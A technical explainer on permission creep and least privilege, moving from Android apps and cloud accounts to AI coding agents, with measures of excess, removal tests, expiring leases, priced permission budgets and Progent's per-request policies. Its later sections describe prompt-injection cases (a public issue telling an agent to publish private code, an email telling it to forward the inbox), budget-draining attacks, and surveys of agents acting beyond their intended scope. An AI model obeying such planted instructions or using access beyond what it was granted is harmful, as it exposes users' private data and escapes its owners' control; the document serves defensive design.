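Android apps provide some of the best long-run evidence, because each version of an app lists the permissions it requests. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, following each app for at least three years. The apps added a permission 857 times and removed one 183 times. Changes to Android itself explained only 19 of these 1,040 events.

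An app may request more permissions because it does more, so growth alone doesn't prove excess. Wei and colleagues therefore used a tool called Stowaway to look for permissions that an app requests but never uses. During the study, 19.6% of the apps went from having no excess permissions to having some, and 11.6% went from having some to having none. Another 25.2% had excess permissions at the start and kept them. Some developers also removed sensitive permissions they had added earlier. Facebook's app gained many in its early versions and later dropped a good number of them.

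A larger study, *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016), found the same tendency, although the changes were small. It used seven snapshots of the store taken between October 2014 and June 2016, covering about 1.6 million apps, and counted only permissions that guard sensitive data. In an average quarter, most updated apps kept the same sensitive permissions, while 13.2% added at least one and 7.9% removed at least one. Among apps present in every snapshot, the average rose from 5.1 to 5.5 permissions for the most downloaded group and from 3.47 to 3.50 for the least downloaded group.

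Developers added the right to change a user's calendar more often than any other permission, and they also removed it most often. Taylor and Martinovic suspect that developers were unsure whether they needed it. Users could easily miss some additions because Android automatically granted a new permission if they had already accepted another in the same group.

*Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) found that current versions of apps declared three sensitive permissions on average, but their code appeared to use only one. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (Goenka, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Calciati and Gorla in which 49% of 14,000 Android apps asked for more permissions in later releases. It also describes similar growth among Amazon Alexa add-ons over three years and among custom versions of ChatGPT over ten months.

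Goenka and colleagues studied third-party Zoom apps from December 2023 to December 2024 and found that excessive requests for data increased, particularly among newer apps. Some of the growth across a marketplace may therefore come from new apps that ask for a lot from the start, rather than from existing apps slowly gathering permissions.

### GitHub workflows and cloud accounts

A GitHub workflow is an automated job, such as running tests whenever someone changes the code. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows had more privileges than they needed (*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, 2022, cited by Parkinson and colleagues).

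Creep is unlikely to explain such a high figure by itself. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that only 33% of 24,436 workflow files state which permissions the job should have. The rest rely on a default setting, so many workflows probably had excess permissions from their first day.

The widely repeated figure that only 1% of cloud account permissions are ever used comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. The table compares it with figures from Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) and *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024). The last row comes from a joint study of workplace software by two security companies, published as Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) and Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused*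 (2026).

| Report | Accounts | Use of permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | People and programs in the cloud | More than 90% of accounts used under 5% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | People and programs in the cloud | 1% of permissions used |
| Microsoft, 2024 | People and programs in the cloud | 2% of permissions used |
| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers in workplace applications | 4% of permissions used in 90 days |

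The 1% figure depends heavily on administrator accounts. More than half of the accounts had every permission on every resource, and the main cloud platforms together offered over 40,000 permissions. An account that held them all would have to use 400 different permissions to reach 1%, so the figure partly reflects how many permissions the platforms offer.

The number of permissions also keeps growing. Microsoft counted 51,000 in 2023, up from 40,000 a year earlier. When a cloud provider adds a service, an account with permission to do everything can use it immediately, so the account's excess permissions grow even if nobody has changed its policy.

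Much of the excess in the 2026 study is in accounts that people rarely use. Cyera reports that in most applications, only 4% of workers do anything over 90 days. These active workers use 17% of their permissions, which is the better comparison for an agent that works every day.

All these companies sell products for finding or removing excess permissions, and their data comes largely from customers. The customers differ from year to year, so the change from 1% to 2% doesn't show that things improved. There is some evidence of progress, though, because the share of accounts used by programs that were inactive for 90 days fell from 80% to 40% between 2022 and 2023. Microsoft partly credits its own product for this.

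Oso explains the excess in much the same way as the model above. Someone grants a permission to unblock a project or run a report, and nobody revokes it afterwards. This is plausible, but the published figures establish only how large the excess is. They don't show how it built up, because they don't follow individual permissions from grant to disuse.

### What is known about agents in 2026

Researchers have taken snapshots of public repositories, and survey companies have asked organisations about their practices, but no study appears to have followed one agent's policy over time.

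Madatha examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 files that configure coding agents. Only 31 of the files, about 0.5%, declared explicit permissions. Madatha warns that the program that searched for these declarations was fragile, so the true share may be higher. Many of the files are also only written instructions to the agent, which one wouldn't expect to include a permission list.

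About 58% of the agent files had a single commit, meaning nobody had changed them since adding them. Half of them were no more than about four months old, which explains part of this. Even after adjusting for age, people revised agent files less often than workflow files, at a median of 0.4 changes a month compared with 0.6. An unedited file doesn't gain rules, but it also keeps any that the work no longer requires.

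Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, searched 2,660 public agent setups for particular kinds of broad permission. They found that 67 (2.5%) allowed any shell command or gave broad access to a program that can run other code, such as Python. In 101 setups (3.8%), they found another kind of broad permission inside skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. In Claude Code, a skill's permissions last only until the user's next message.

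These percentages probably understate what agents can do. Anthropic found that rules allowing interpreters are far more common among Claude Code users, and rules that people save on their own machines may not appear in a public repository. Kapner and colleagues also chose repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, whose owners may take more care than most. But a broad rule in a file may have no effect if another setting overrides it. Kapner and colleagues' scanner at first counted rules for the search program `find` as broad, because `find` can start other programs. They removed 62 findings after learning that Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use.

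Organisations report that the work they give agents is expanding faster than their controls over it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit everything an agent does. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what agents may do as one of their two main controls.

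Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." This is one executive's opinion, but it fits the asymmetry in the model, where restricting an agent risks interrupting useful work today to prevent an accident that might never happen.

AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 202 executives at large companies. Although 94% were confident that their agents didn't exceed the permissions they needed, 65% reported agents acting outside their intended scope. The source is a short AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, so the exact survey questions are uncertain. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), which is based on accounts rather than opinions, found that Amazon's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions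 in 18% of organisations.

### Why agents' policies keep changing

In the model, excess levels off if the tasks stay the same and breakages run out. With agents, several things keep that from happening.

Agents can gain excess permissions when their tools change. An MCP server gives an agent a set of tools, and a new version may offer more. If the policy allows every tool on the server, the agent can use the new ones immediately. Kapner and colleagues found that 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with MCP servers named a package without pinning its version, so a later installation could bring in different tools without any change to the configuration.

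A new model can have a similar effect. Suppose the documentation agent's first model deploys the site with a command-line program, and its successor calls the hosting service directly. The team adds permission for the direct calls after the first denial and keeps the old permission, since nothing is wrong with it. If model $m$ uses the permissions $A_m$ for the same task, then after $M$ models the policy contains

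$$A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_M,$$

although the current model needs only $A_M$. The task hasn't changed, but the policy allows every way of doing it that the team has ever used.

Agents also gain permissions as their tasks expand. An agent that started by correcting pages may later answer bug reports and prepare releases. If the team then assigns releases to another agent, both agents may have permission to upload them.

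Shared credentials make excess permissions harder to see. An agent that works through a person's account starts with every permission that person has accumulated. When several agents share one token, it must cover all their work, so each agent also holds the permissions the others need. The service's log may then record a write to a repository without identifying which agent made it, so a permission that only one agent needs will look used for all of them.

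People also copy configurations. Madatha found that about 10% of the configuration files in the study, including workflow files, were exact duplicates of files in other, independent repositories. A team that copies another team's policy gets the same rules, even if its work is different.

### Three ways to measure excess

A team would like to count the permissions in its policy that the agent doesn't need. It can't observe need directly, so the usual substitute is use. Let $P$ be the permissions in the policy and $U$ those that the agent used during some period, often 90 days. The simplest measure is the number of unused permissions,

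$$|P \setminus U|.$$

Microsoft calls the difference between granted and used permissions the "permissions gap". Its size depends on what counts as one permission. Oso gives the example of a worker who opens 10 of the 500 records in a sales system. The worker has used all of the permission if it is the right to read records, but only 2% of their permissions if each record is a separate one.

The second measure gives each unused permission a weight $w(x)$ for the damage it could do, and adds up the weights:

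$$\sum_{x \in P \setminus U} w(x).$$

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which includes changing permissions. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order follows the access levels that GitHub and AWS use. Reading a public page counts the same as reading a customer's file, because the weights leave out confidentiality and the researchers handle sensitive data separately. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index uses similar information. It compares the permissions granted with those used and accounts for access to high-risk resources.

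The third measure includes time. If the agent holds permission $x$ for a time $h(x)$, the total is

$$\sum_{x \in P} w(x)\,h(x).$$

Parkinson and colleagues call this authority-time, and they count only permissions beyond a small set that the agent always holds. In their invented example, an agent repairing a failed build reads the code for six minutes, then holds both read and write permission for another six before giving them up. With their weights, this comes to $6 \times 1 + 6 \times 4 = 30$ weighted minutes. If the agent held both permissions for 20 minutes from the start, the total would be 80. The first two measures can't distinguish these cases, because the agent holds and uses the same two permissions in both.

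The table applies the measures to the documentation agent after a year. Its policy has grown from the 12 permissions it needs to 20.

| Permission | Number | Weight of each | Needed? | Used in the last 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, package registry and release upload | 11 | 1 or 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Rollback | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Reading a retired product's folders | 6 | 1 | No | No |
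| Writing to the product's code | 1 | 3 | No | Yes, during a detour |
| Changing the repository's settings | 1 | 9 | No | No |

Eight of the 20 permissions went unused and eight are over-grants, but they aren't the same eight. If the team removed every unused permission, the agent would lose its rollback permission and could still change the product's code.

At ten runs a day, there is about a one in ten chance that 90 days will pass without a rollback, so the mistake over rollback isn't especially unlucky. A task that comes up once a year will usually fall outside a 90-day period. Cyera says that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing", but that is true only if nobody needs the access later.

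The mistake over the product's code is a particular problem with agents. A person with broad access leaves most of it unused, so unused permissions are a fairly good sign of excess. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task requires, and each time they do, the log records an excessive permission as used. An agent that used every permission in an excessive policy would therefore score better on this measure than one that used only what it needed.

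Weights help the team decide where to start. The settings permission is one of eight unused permissions, but it accounts for 9 of their total weight of 18. Time helps explain how it became excess. Suppose a developer granted it for a one-hour repair and forgot to revoke it, so the agent held it for 90 days. The repair needed 9 weighted hours, but the agent held 19,440.

Authority-time also needs interpretation. The rollback permission is idle nearly all the time, but the team has good reason to keep it. A high figure shows where a shorter grant would make a difference, but the team still has to decide whether the shorter grant is worth the delay.

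### The removal test

Taking a permission away is a more direct way to find out whether the agent needs it. This removal test goes further than SPOKE's check of Android rules because it repeats the work without the permission. The test has four steps.

1. The team collects a set of tasks, including staged versions of rare ones, and runs them in a test environment with the full policy enforced. This establishes how often the agent succeeds.
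2. It removes one rule and runs the tasks again, several times each.
3. If the agent still does the work properly, the team leaves the rule out. If a task fails for lack of the permission, the team puts the rule back.
4. It moves on to the next rule, testing it against the policy as it now stands.

The fourth step matters because two rules can allow the same task. If the agent can get a package from either of two places, it will still pass the test when only one of the two rules is removed. A team that tested each rule against the full policy and then deleted every rule the agent had passed without would remove both, and the next build would fail.

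Testing 20 permissions in separate rules, with 50 runs for each, would take the documentation team 1,000 runs. That is 100 days at the agent's usual pace, although the team could run several copies of the test environment at once.

Fifty runs are too few to reliably detect rare needs. If one run in 100 needs a permission, a 50-run test will wrongly mark it as unnecessary about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), unless the team stages a situation that requires it.

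The test can also make an unnecessary rule look essential, because agents fail for reasons other than missing permissions. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its runs even with every permission it needs. The chance of at least one failure in 50 runs is then about 92%, so a team that required all 50 runs to succeed before dropping a rule would keep nearly every rule. The team should check the log of each failed run for a denial that the removed rule would have prevented. If there isn't one, the failure probably had another cause.

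A successful run can also be misleading. Without access to the package registry, the agent might copy an old version of the package from another project. The site would build, and the test would show that the registry permission is unnecessary, but the agent would now depend on a folder it shouldn't be using. The team has to check how the agent completed the task and which other permissions it used.

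Removing whole rules can't show that a rule is too broad. The documentation agent can't work without `docs/**`, so the rule looks necessary even though it also exposes the deployment key. To find this excess, the team has to test narrower replacements for the rule. It also has to try removing broad rules before narrow ones. If the policy contains both `docs/**` and `docs/install.md`, removing the narrow rule first never causes a failure, because the broad rule covers the same file. The team would then drop the narrow rule and keep the broad one.

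The result can also depend on the testing order when two permissions meet the same need. Suppose the agent can get the diagram plugin from the registry or from a shared folder on the machine. If the team tests removing the registry permission first, the agent switches to the folder, and the team keeps access to the folder. Reversing the order leaves access to the registry instead. Both policies are minimal, meaning the team can't remove another rule without breaking something. With ten independent choices of this kind, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, minimal policies.

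It is sensible to try removing the most dangerous permissions first, in case the agent can manage with safer ones. This doesn't always give the lowest total weight. If one write permission could replace four read permissions, removing the write permission first would leave a weight of 4 instead of 3. The team might still prefer the four read permissions, since an agent that can only read can't damage the site.

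## Removing permissions and letting them expire

Testing every rule by removing it and repeating the agent's work is slow, so few teams will do it often. Large systems mostly decide what to remove by how long ago an account or app last used its access, which is quicker to check. This removes a lot of excess access, but also permissions that legitimate work needs only occasionally. A team can grant those when they are needed and set them to expire automatically.

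### Removal by last use

Netflix's *Repokid* is an open-source tool that removes unused permissions from AWS roles. Travis McPeak, one of its developers, explains the method in Farrow's *Interview with Travis McPeak* (2018). Netflix gives each new application a role with a standard set of mostly harmless permissions. Repokid collects AWS's records of what the role uses and, after a waiting period, rewrites the policy without the unused permissions. By default it skips roles less than 90 days old, and a scheduled removal can go ahead after seven days.

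Repokid stores earlier versions of each policy, so an administrator can restore one if an application breaks. A developer who wants a permission back needs only a quick conversation with the security team, instead of the manual review Netflix used to require. McPeak reasons that the developer will either use the permission or lose it again. Automatic removal makes a mistaken grant less harmful, so the team can answer requests quickly.

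Netflix excludes applications that need some permissions only occasionally and reviews these applications by hand. McPeak says there are relatively few. The documentation agent would be one such application, as would most agents that have to recover from their own failures.

McPeak also says the approach "eventually generates perfect least-privilege policies", because the application uses every permission it keeps. That claim is too strong for an agent, which may keep using a permission for steps its task doesn't require. The records can also be coarse. According to *Steampipe + Access Advisor*, AWS at first recorded only when a role had last used a whole service, and began adding individual actions in 2020. With service-level records, an agent that only reads files in S3 keeps its permission to delete them. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021)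 pointed out that some actions never reached the log. A tool that removes every permission missing from such a log could take away one the agent uses daily.

Google's IAM recommender also looks at the last 90 days. *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* (Wang and Yadav, 2019) says these records can be incomplete because of holidays and infrequent scheduled jobs. A model therefore predicts which unused permissions an account will probably need. If many accounts that use permissions A and B also use C, the recommender may keep C for an account that has used only A and B. This could let the documentation agent keep its rollback permission if other accounts that deploy websites also roll them back. The model helps less with unusual needs, because Google drops uncommon patterns from the training data to protect privacy.

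Google leaves the decision to an administrator, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*. An administrator who applies a recommendation can reverse it within 90 days, according to *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations*. AWS's Security Hub works similarly, with a fixed 90-day period. It checks again every 24 hours and closes a finding if the account starts using the permission, according to *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*.

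Identifying unused permissions depends on what counts as use. In Google Cloud, a program can check which of a list of permissions it holds, and the recommender treats every permission on the list as used. If a team had a program check the agent's permissions before each task, so that the task doesn't stop halfway, every permission it checked would look active.

Android applies the idea to whole apps. If someone doesn't use an app for "a few months", Android resets the permissions they gave it, according to Android Developers' *App hibernation*. Reopening the app doesn't restore them, so the user has to grant them again. Users can exempt apps that work mainly in the background, such as one that reports a child's location. Google told The Register (2021) that it had deliberately left the period vague so that nobody could game it. The blog post *Android 12* reports that one phone owner looked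 up the setting and found it was 90 days. The feature began with Android 11, and the Android Developers Blog (2021) announced that it would be extended to phones running Android 6 to 10.

An agent that works every day would never trigger Android's rule, however many of its permissions went unused. A team that copies this design needs to track the use of each permission separately.

| System | Waiting period | Who makes the change | The way back |
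|---|---|---|---|
| Repokid | Skips roles under 90 days old; 7 days' delay for scheduled removals | The tool | Restore a saved policy |
| Google Cloud | 90 days, or 30 or 60 for single projects | An administrator | Reverse the change within 90 days |
| AWS Security Hub | 90 days | An administrator | Using the permission before its removal closes the finding |
| Android | "A few months" without using the app | The phone | The user grants the permissions again |

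### Published results

In *Achieve least privilege with less effort using IAM Recommender* (Yadav and Zhang, 2020), Google's customer Veolia, a French company, says it removed 1.2 million permissions from just over 1,000 accounts. That averages more than 1,000 permissions per account, which is plausible because Google's broad Editor role alone contained over 2,000. *Enforcing least privilege by bulk-applying IAM recommendations* (Sytsma and Mishra, 2021) reports that Veolia saw "no adverse effects", but doesn't explain how Veolia checked or for how long. Google was also promoting its own product.

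D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*. Their tool narrows an existing AWS policy as far as it can while keeping the policy readable and still allowing every logged request. They tested it on 11 roles that coworkers at Amazon volunteered, using three months of logs for each. It removed 76% of the permitted actions on average, and cut one role from 235 actions to 2.

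They also tested whether a shorter log would have been enough. For each role, they built a policy from the first part of the log and checked how many of the requests in the whole log it would allow. With the first 10% of the log, one role's policy allowed only 62% of the requests. The first half was enough for every role's policy to allow all of them. The failures came from roles that created resources or wrote data early on and deleted or moved them later.

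This is a good result for steady work. But all the requests came from the same three months, so the test couldn't detect a task that comes up once a year. It also counted individual requests, and each role made about 65,000 to 322,000 of them. A rollback needs few requests, so a policy that blocked rollbacks could still score close to 100%.

### The removal window for the documentation agent

Suppose the documentation team removes any permission that the agent hasn't used for $w$ runs. If a run needs the permission with probability $p$, the chance that a window of $w$ runs contains no use is

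$$(1-p)^w.$$

With a window of 90 runs, the team would lose the registry permission in about 1% of windows, release upload in 40% and rollback in 80%. At ten runs a day, 90 runs take nine days. An agent that runs once a day would take 90 days, so under the usual cloud setting it would be far more likely than a busy agent to lose permissions it rarely uses. The team should therefore count runs as well as days.

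The table compares three windows on the assumption that the agent's work stays the same and the team restores a permission after each denial. AWS's walkthrough for replacing a role's policy uses the last seven days of activity.

| Window | Time at ten runs a day | Registry unused | Upload unused | Rollback unused | Breakages in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 runs | 7 days | 3% | 49% | 84% | 8.4 |
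| 90 runs | 9 days | 1% | 40% | 80% | 6.5 |
| 900 runs | 90 days | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% | 0.3 |

The last column sums $1000\,p(1-p)^w$ over the three permissions, since a breakage happens when the agent needs a permission it hasn't used for $w$ runs. The coverage gap after a trial is calculated the same way. A policy that keeps only what the agent used in its last 90 runs is the policy that a fresh 90-run trial would produce. If the team staged a failed deployment to discover the rollback permission, removal by last use would take that permission away again.

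A longer window avoids most of the breakages but also keeps every over-grant in place for longer. The permission to change the repository's settings, left over from a one-hour repair, would last 90 days instead of nine. Sanders and Yue (2018) write in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* that such policies are "always imperfect" and must balance the risk of granting too much against the effort of correcting what is missing.

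No single window suits all three rare permissions. The agent uses the registry often enough to keep access under the 90-day rule. It should always hold the rollback permission, so the team can exempt that permission from removal. The agent needs release upload about once every ten days and could damage the live site with it at any other time. If the team grants release upload for 20 minutes at the start of each release, the agent holds it about 0.14% of the time. Most rare needs are more like release upload than rollback, and a quick temporary grant serves them better than a permanent rule.

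### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires after a set time unless someone renews it, so nobody has to remember to remove it or work out from a log whether the agent still needs it. Google Cloud has a similar feature in preview for groups of people who seldom use their access. An administrator can replace a group's permanent access with temporary access granted on request.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while an agent is working or let them expire. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the consent for it has lapsed.

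Writing an end time in the policy isn't enough by itself. A lease also depends on the following.

- **The credential has to expire too.** If the agent holds a password or a permanent key, it can continue after the lease ends. Netflix replaced permanent keys with short-lived ones that the system renews automatically, as McPeak describes in *Netflix's layered approach to reducing risk of credential compromise*. A GitHub App can issue tokens limited to named repositories and permissions, but these last an hour, so a 20-minute lease needs something more.
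- **Revocation has to work during use.** The service, or a proxy in front of it, has to check whether a token is still valid. Parkinson and colleagues note that even then, cached tokens may work for a while and requests already under way will finish. A team should measure this delay, because a 20-minute lease with a 15-minute delay is really a 35-minute lease.
- **No other permission may cover the same access.** *Aletheia* (2026), which tests coding agents' permissions by removing them, counts a removal only if it strictly reduces what the agent can reach. The same check is useful for leases. If the agent's ordinary policy lets it write anywhere in the site's storage, the end of an upload lease changes nothing.
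- **The agent has to finish in time.** A lease that runs out halfway through an upload causes the damage that the rollback permission is meant to repair. The agent should check the remaining time before it starts, and ask for a renewal if the upload won't fit.

Ending a lease also doesn't undo what the agent has already read or sent. If a few seconds of misuse would do permanent harm, the team should require approval for each use.

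### Elastic least privilege

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is a system built around leases. Its main addition is a price for each extra permission, which the agent sees before choosing how to do a task and pays for as long as it holds the permission.

A 2004 report for the US intelligence community by the advisory group JASON suggested pricing access in tokens, each worth the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Later designs gave employees budgets, but their designers worried that people would find the decisions tiresome or spend everything before the budget expired. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, but the threat of an audit won't deter it, so the system has to enforce the budget.

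Three limits define what the agent can hold.

| Limit | Who sets it | Documentation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which the agent always holds at no cost | The agent's owner | The nine routine permissions, the registry and rollback |
| Envelope, the most it can get without a change of policy | The agent's owner | The baseline and release upload |
| Ceiling, which no budget can exceed | The organisation's security staff | No deleting the repository, and no forbidden combinations |

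The main rule forbids an agent from having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues take this rule from an existing guideline, the Agents Rule of Two. The system counts every permission the agent has held since the session began, including any it has given up.

A trusted program called the issuer hands out credentials and keeps the accounts. For every permission above the baseline, it charges by the minute. The total rate is

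$$\rho = s\sum_g h_g\,w_g, \qquad s=\frac{1}{1-\phi}.$$

Here $w_g$ is the same weight as in authority-time (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration). The multiplier $s$ grows with $\phi$, the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the combination's three elements and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses the third element whatever the agent offers to pay. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently, including refused ones, so a burst of requests soon becomes expensive.

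Holding a permission draws down the agent's budget, which refills steadily up to a maximum. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases. In the example settings, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Access returns to the baseline when the lease runs out or when the agent gives the permission back early to save its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. Expiry and withdrawal don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

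If a request is within the envelope and the ceiling but the agent doesn't have enough credit for it, the issuer passes the request to the owner. The owner can approve extra credit that works only for that request and expires with its lease.

If the agent has leased the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding it to the baseline. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that the work needs the permission, but the organisation may still not want the agent to hold it permanently. The system also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time.

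### The build-fix example

Parkinson and colleagues use the build repair from their authority-time example, set in a public repository, to show how permissions use up an agent's budget. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The agent's baseline permissions let it read public issues, which strangers can write, so one element of the forbidden combination is present from the start. Writing to a public repository adds another.

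As before, the agent reads the code for six minutes, then holds write access as well for another six before giving both up.

| Minutes | Access above the baseline | Multiplier $s$ | Cost per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 | 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | | 93 |

The agent's total is 93 units, and it holds write access for 6 minutes. If it had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, its total would have been 240 units, with write access for all 20 minutes.

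Most of that saving comes from returning the permissions early. An agent that took both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would be charged 144 units, so early return saves 96 and reading first saves another 51. The careful plan would use slightly fewer units if the issuer didn't charge extra for a second request soon after the first. That extra charge is meant to slow down attackers, but it also penalises an agent that asks for a little at a time.

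Both plans fit easily within a budget of 600 units, so the budget wouldn't force the agent to choose the careful one. The benefit depends on whether the model takes the prices into account. Parkinson and colleagues say the figures come from an illustrative simulation, not an experiment with agents, and they leave the effect on real agents as an open question. An agent might ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. They propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices without a limit, and agents with an enforced budget.

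A second simulation shows what the system does without the agent's cooperation. A public issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent leases read access to one more private repository each minute. The cost climbs from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth repository, and the agent can't afford the ninth. The issuer then shows the owner a single request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories, although the task was only to summarise issues. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight repositories it had leased.

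The ceiling stops the agent from publishing anything through the repository, while the budget only limits how much private code it can reach. By the time the budget runs out, the agent has had 11 to 18 minutes with each of eight repositories, which is plenty of time to read them.

### Objections to the elastic model

If a budget is too small, the agent keeps stopping, and if it is too large, it hardly constrains the agent. Parkinson and colleagues answer that an agent that runs out can ask its owner instead of failing, and that the owner sees one combined request instead of many. This helps only if the owner is available and reads the request, and approval fatigue makes it doubtful that the owner will read it. The forbidden combinations also hinder legitimate work. An agent that moves code from a private repository to a public one would need a special exception each time, or a trusted process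 that cleans the code and passes it to a new session.

An attacker could drain the budget by planting an instruction that makes the agent lease permissions it doesn't need until it has too little budget left for the ones it does. Parkinson and colleagues consider this an attack on availability, not a failure of safety, and they point out that an empty budget during a simple task is a useful warning. But losing availability in the middle of a deployment can also do damage. This is another reason to keep the documentation agent's rollback permission in the baseline, where an empty budget can't affect it.

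Prices also don't prevent an agent from holding a low-priced permission indefinitely. Reading the public repository's code costs 1.5 units a minute, and the budget refills at 5 units a minute. Even if the agent had to renew the lease every hour, the extra charge for repeated requests would raise the price only to about 1.6 units a minute, still well below the refill rate. Someone therefore has to review renewals as well as new permissions.

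The hardest problem is that an owner can approve one reasonable addition after another and end up with a very broad baseline after a year. The owner decides deliberately on each proposed addition, and the ceiling blocks the worst combinations, but the baseline can still grow this way if the owner sees only the latest request. Parkinson and colleagues list this problem among their open questions. A simple partial remedy is to show the owner the whole baseline and its total weight with every proposal, and to ask which existing permission the new one could replace.

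### A review routine

To get most of the benefit of expiry, a team needs a named owner for every rule and a list of events that prompt someone to review it, but not a priced budget.

McPeak explains that security staff don't work on each application, so they can't tell when it stops needing a permission. Developers do know, but nothing reminds them to remove the permission. The owner of a rule should therefore be the person responsible for the work it serves, while security staff set the limits that no owner can exceed. Each rule should have a short record of the task it serves, its owner, the date of its last review, and when it ends. For the rollback rule, the record would add that the agent needs it in about one run in 400 and that nobody should remove it just because it is idle.

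| What triggers a review | What to look at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't used a permission for 90 days and at least 900 runs | Whether a known rare task still needs it | The rule's owner |
| A kind of task ends or moves to another agent | Every rule that serves the task | The task's owner |
| The model, the prompt or a tool changes | Old rules the agent no longer uses, and new tools that a broad rule lets in | The person who maintains the agent |
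| The agent has leased the same permission in half of its last 20 tasks | Whether to make it permanent, and what it could replace | The rule's owner and someone from security |
| An owner leaves the team | Every rule that person owned | The team's manager, who names a new owner |
| Three months have passed since the last full review | The whole policy and its total weight | All the owners together |

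The numbers are starting points. An agent that runs once a day would take two and a half years to reach 900 runs, so its owner would have to rely on staged tests and knowledge of the work instead.

Some removals don't need a meeting. Yadav and Zhang describe how Uber removes broad roles daily, using a program that assesses the risk and selects which removals need a human check. Uber opens a ticket for every change. The documentation team could do the same for permissions whose absence would only delay a page. It would warn the owner a week ahead, save the current policy and then remove the rule. If the agent turns out to need the rule, the team should restore only that rule, because the saved policy may contain other permissions that someone has since removed for good reason.

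If an owner doesn't reply to the warning, the team should let ordinary permissions lapse, because they will soon learn from a breakage if anyone needed them. A permission for recovering from a failure should stay until someone decides whether to remove it, because the breakage would come in the middle of a recovery.

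## Deriving permissions from the task or the code instead

A team can draft a policy before the agent runs. It can estimate what the agent will need from the user's request, look up what each permission allows in the connected services' documentation, and read the source code of the agent's tools to see what they do. The resulting policy can include permissions that a trial would take months to uncover, but also many that the agent will never use.

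The minimum permissions for a task are hard to determine by any method. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an agent's action as excessive if it lies outside the smallest set that the request requires. They call that set "oracle-defined" and point out that it's often unknown in advance. Each way of deriving a policy substitutes something that can be read, such as the task or the code, for the oracle.

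### From the user's request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a new policy for every request. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to follow whatever instructions are in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week".

1. The model reads the request and the list of tools. It allows only a search for that email.
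2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. This expands the policy, so someone has to approve it.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. This only narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
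4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes permission to send email, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

No model decides which updates are expansions. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a change to $P'$ is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and an expansion otherwise. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, makes the comparison. Swapping one permission for another therefore counts as an expansion.

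Under Progent, an agent's permissions can only shrink during a task unless an expansion is approved. But Progent accepts the model's first policy as it is unless the team asks for a review. Without that review, any unnecessary permissions it grants never come up for approval.

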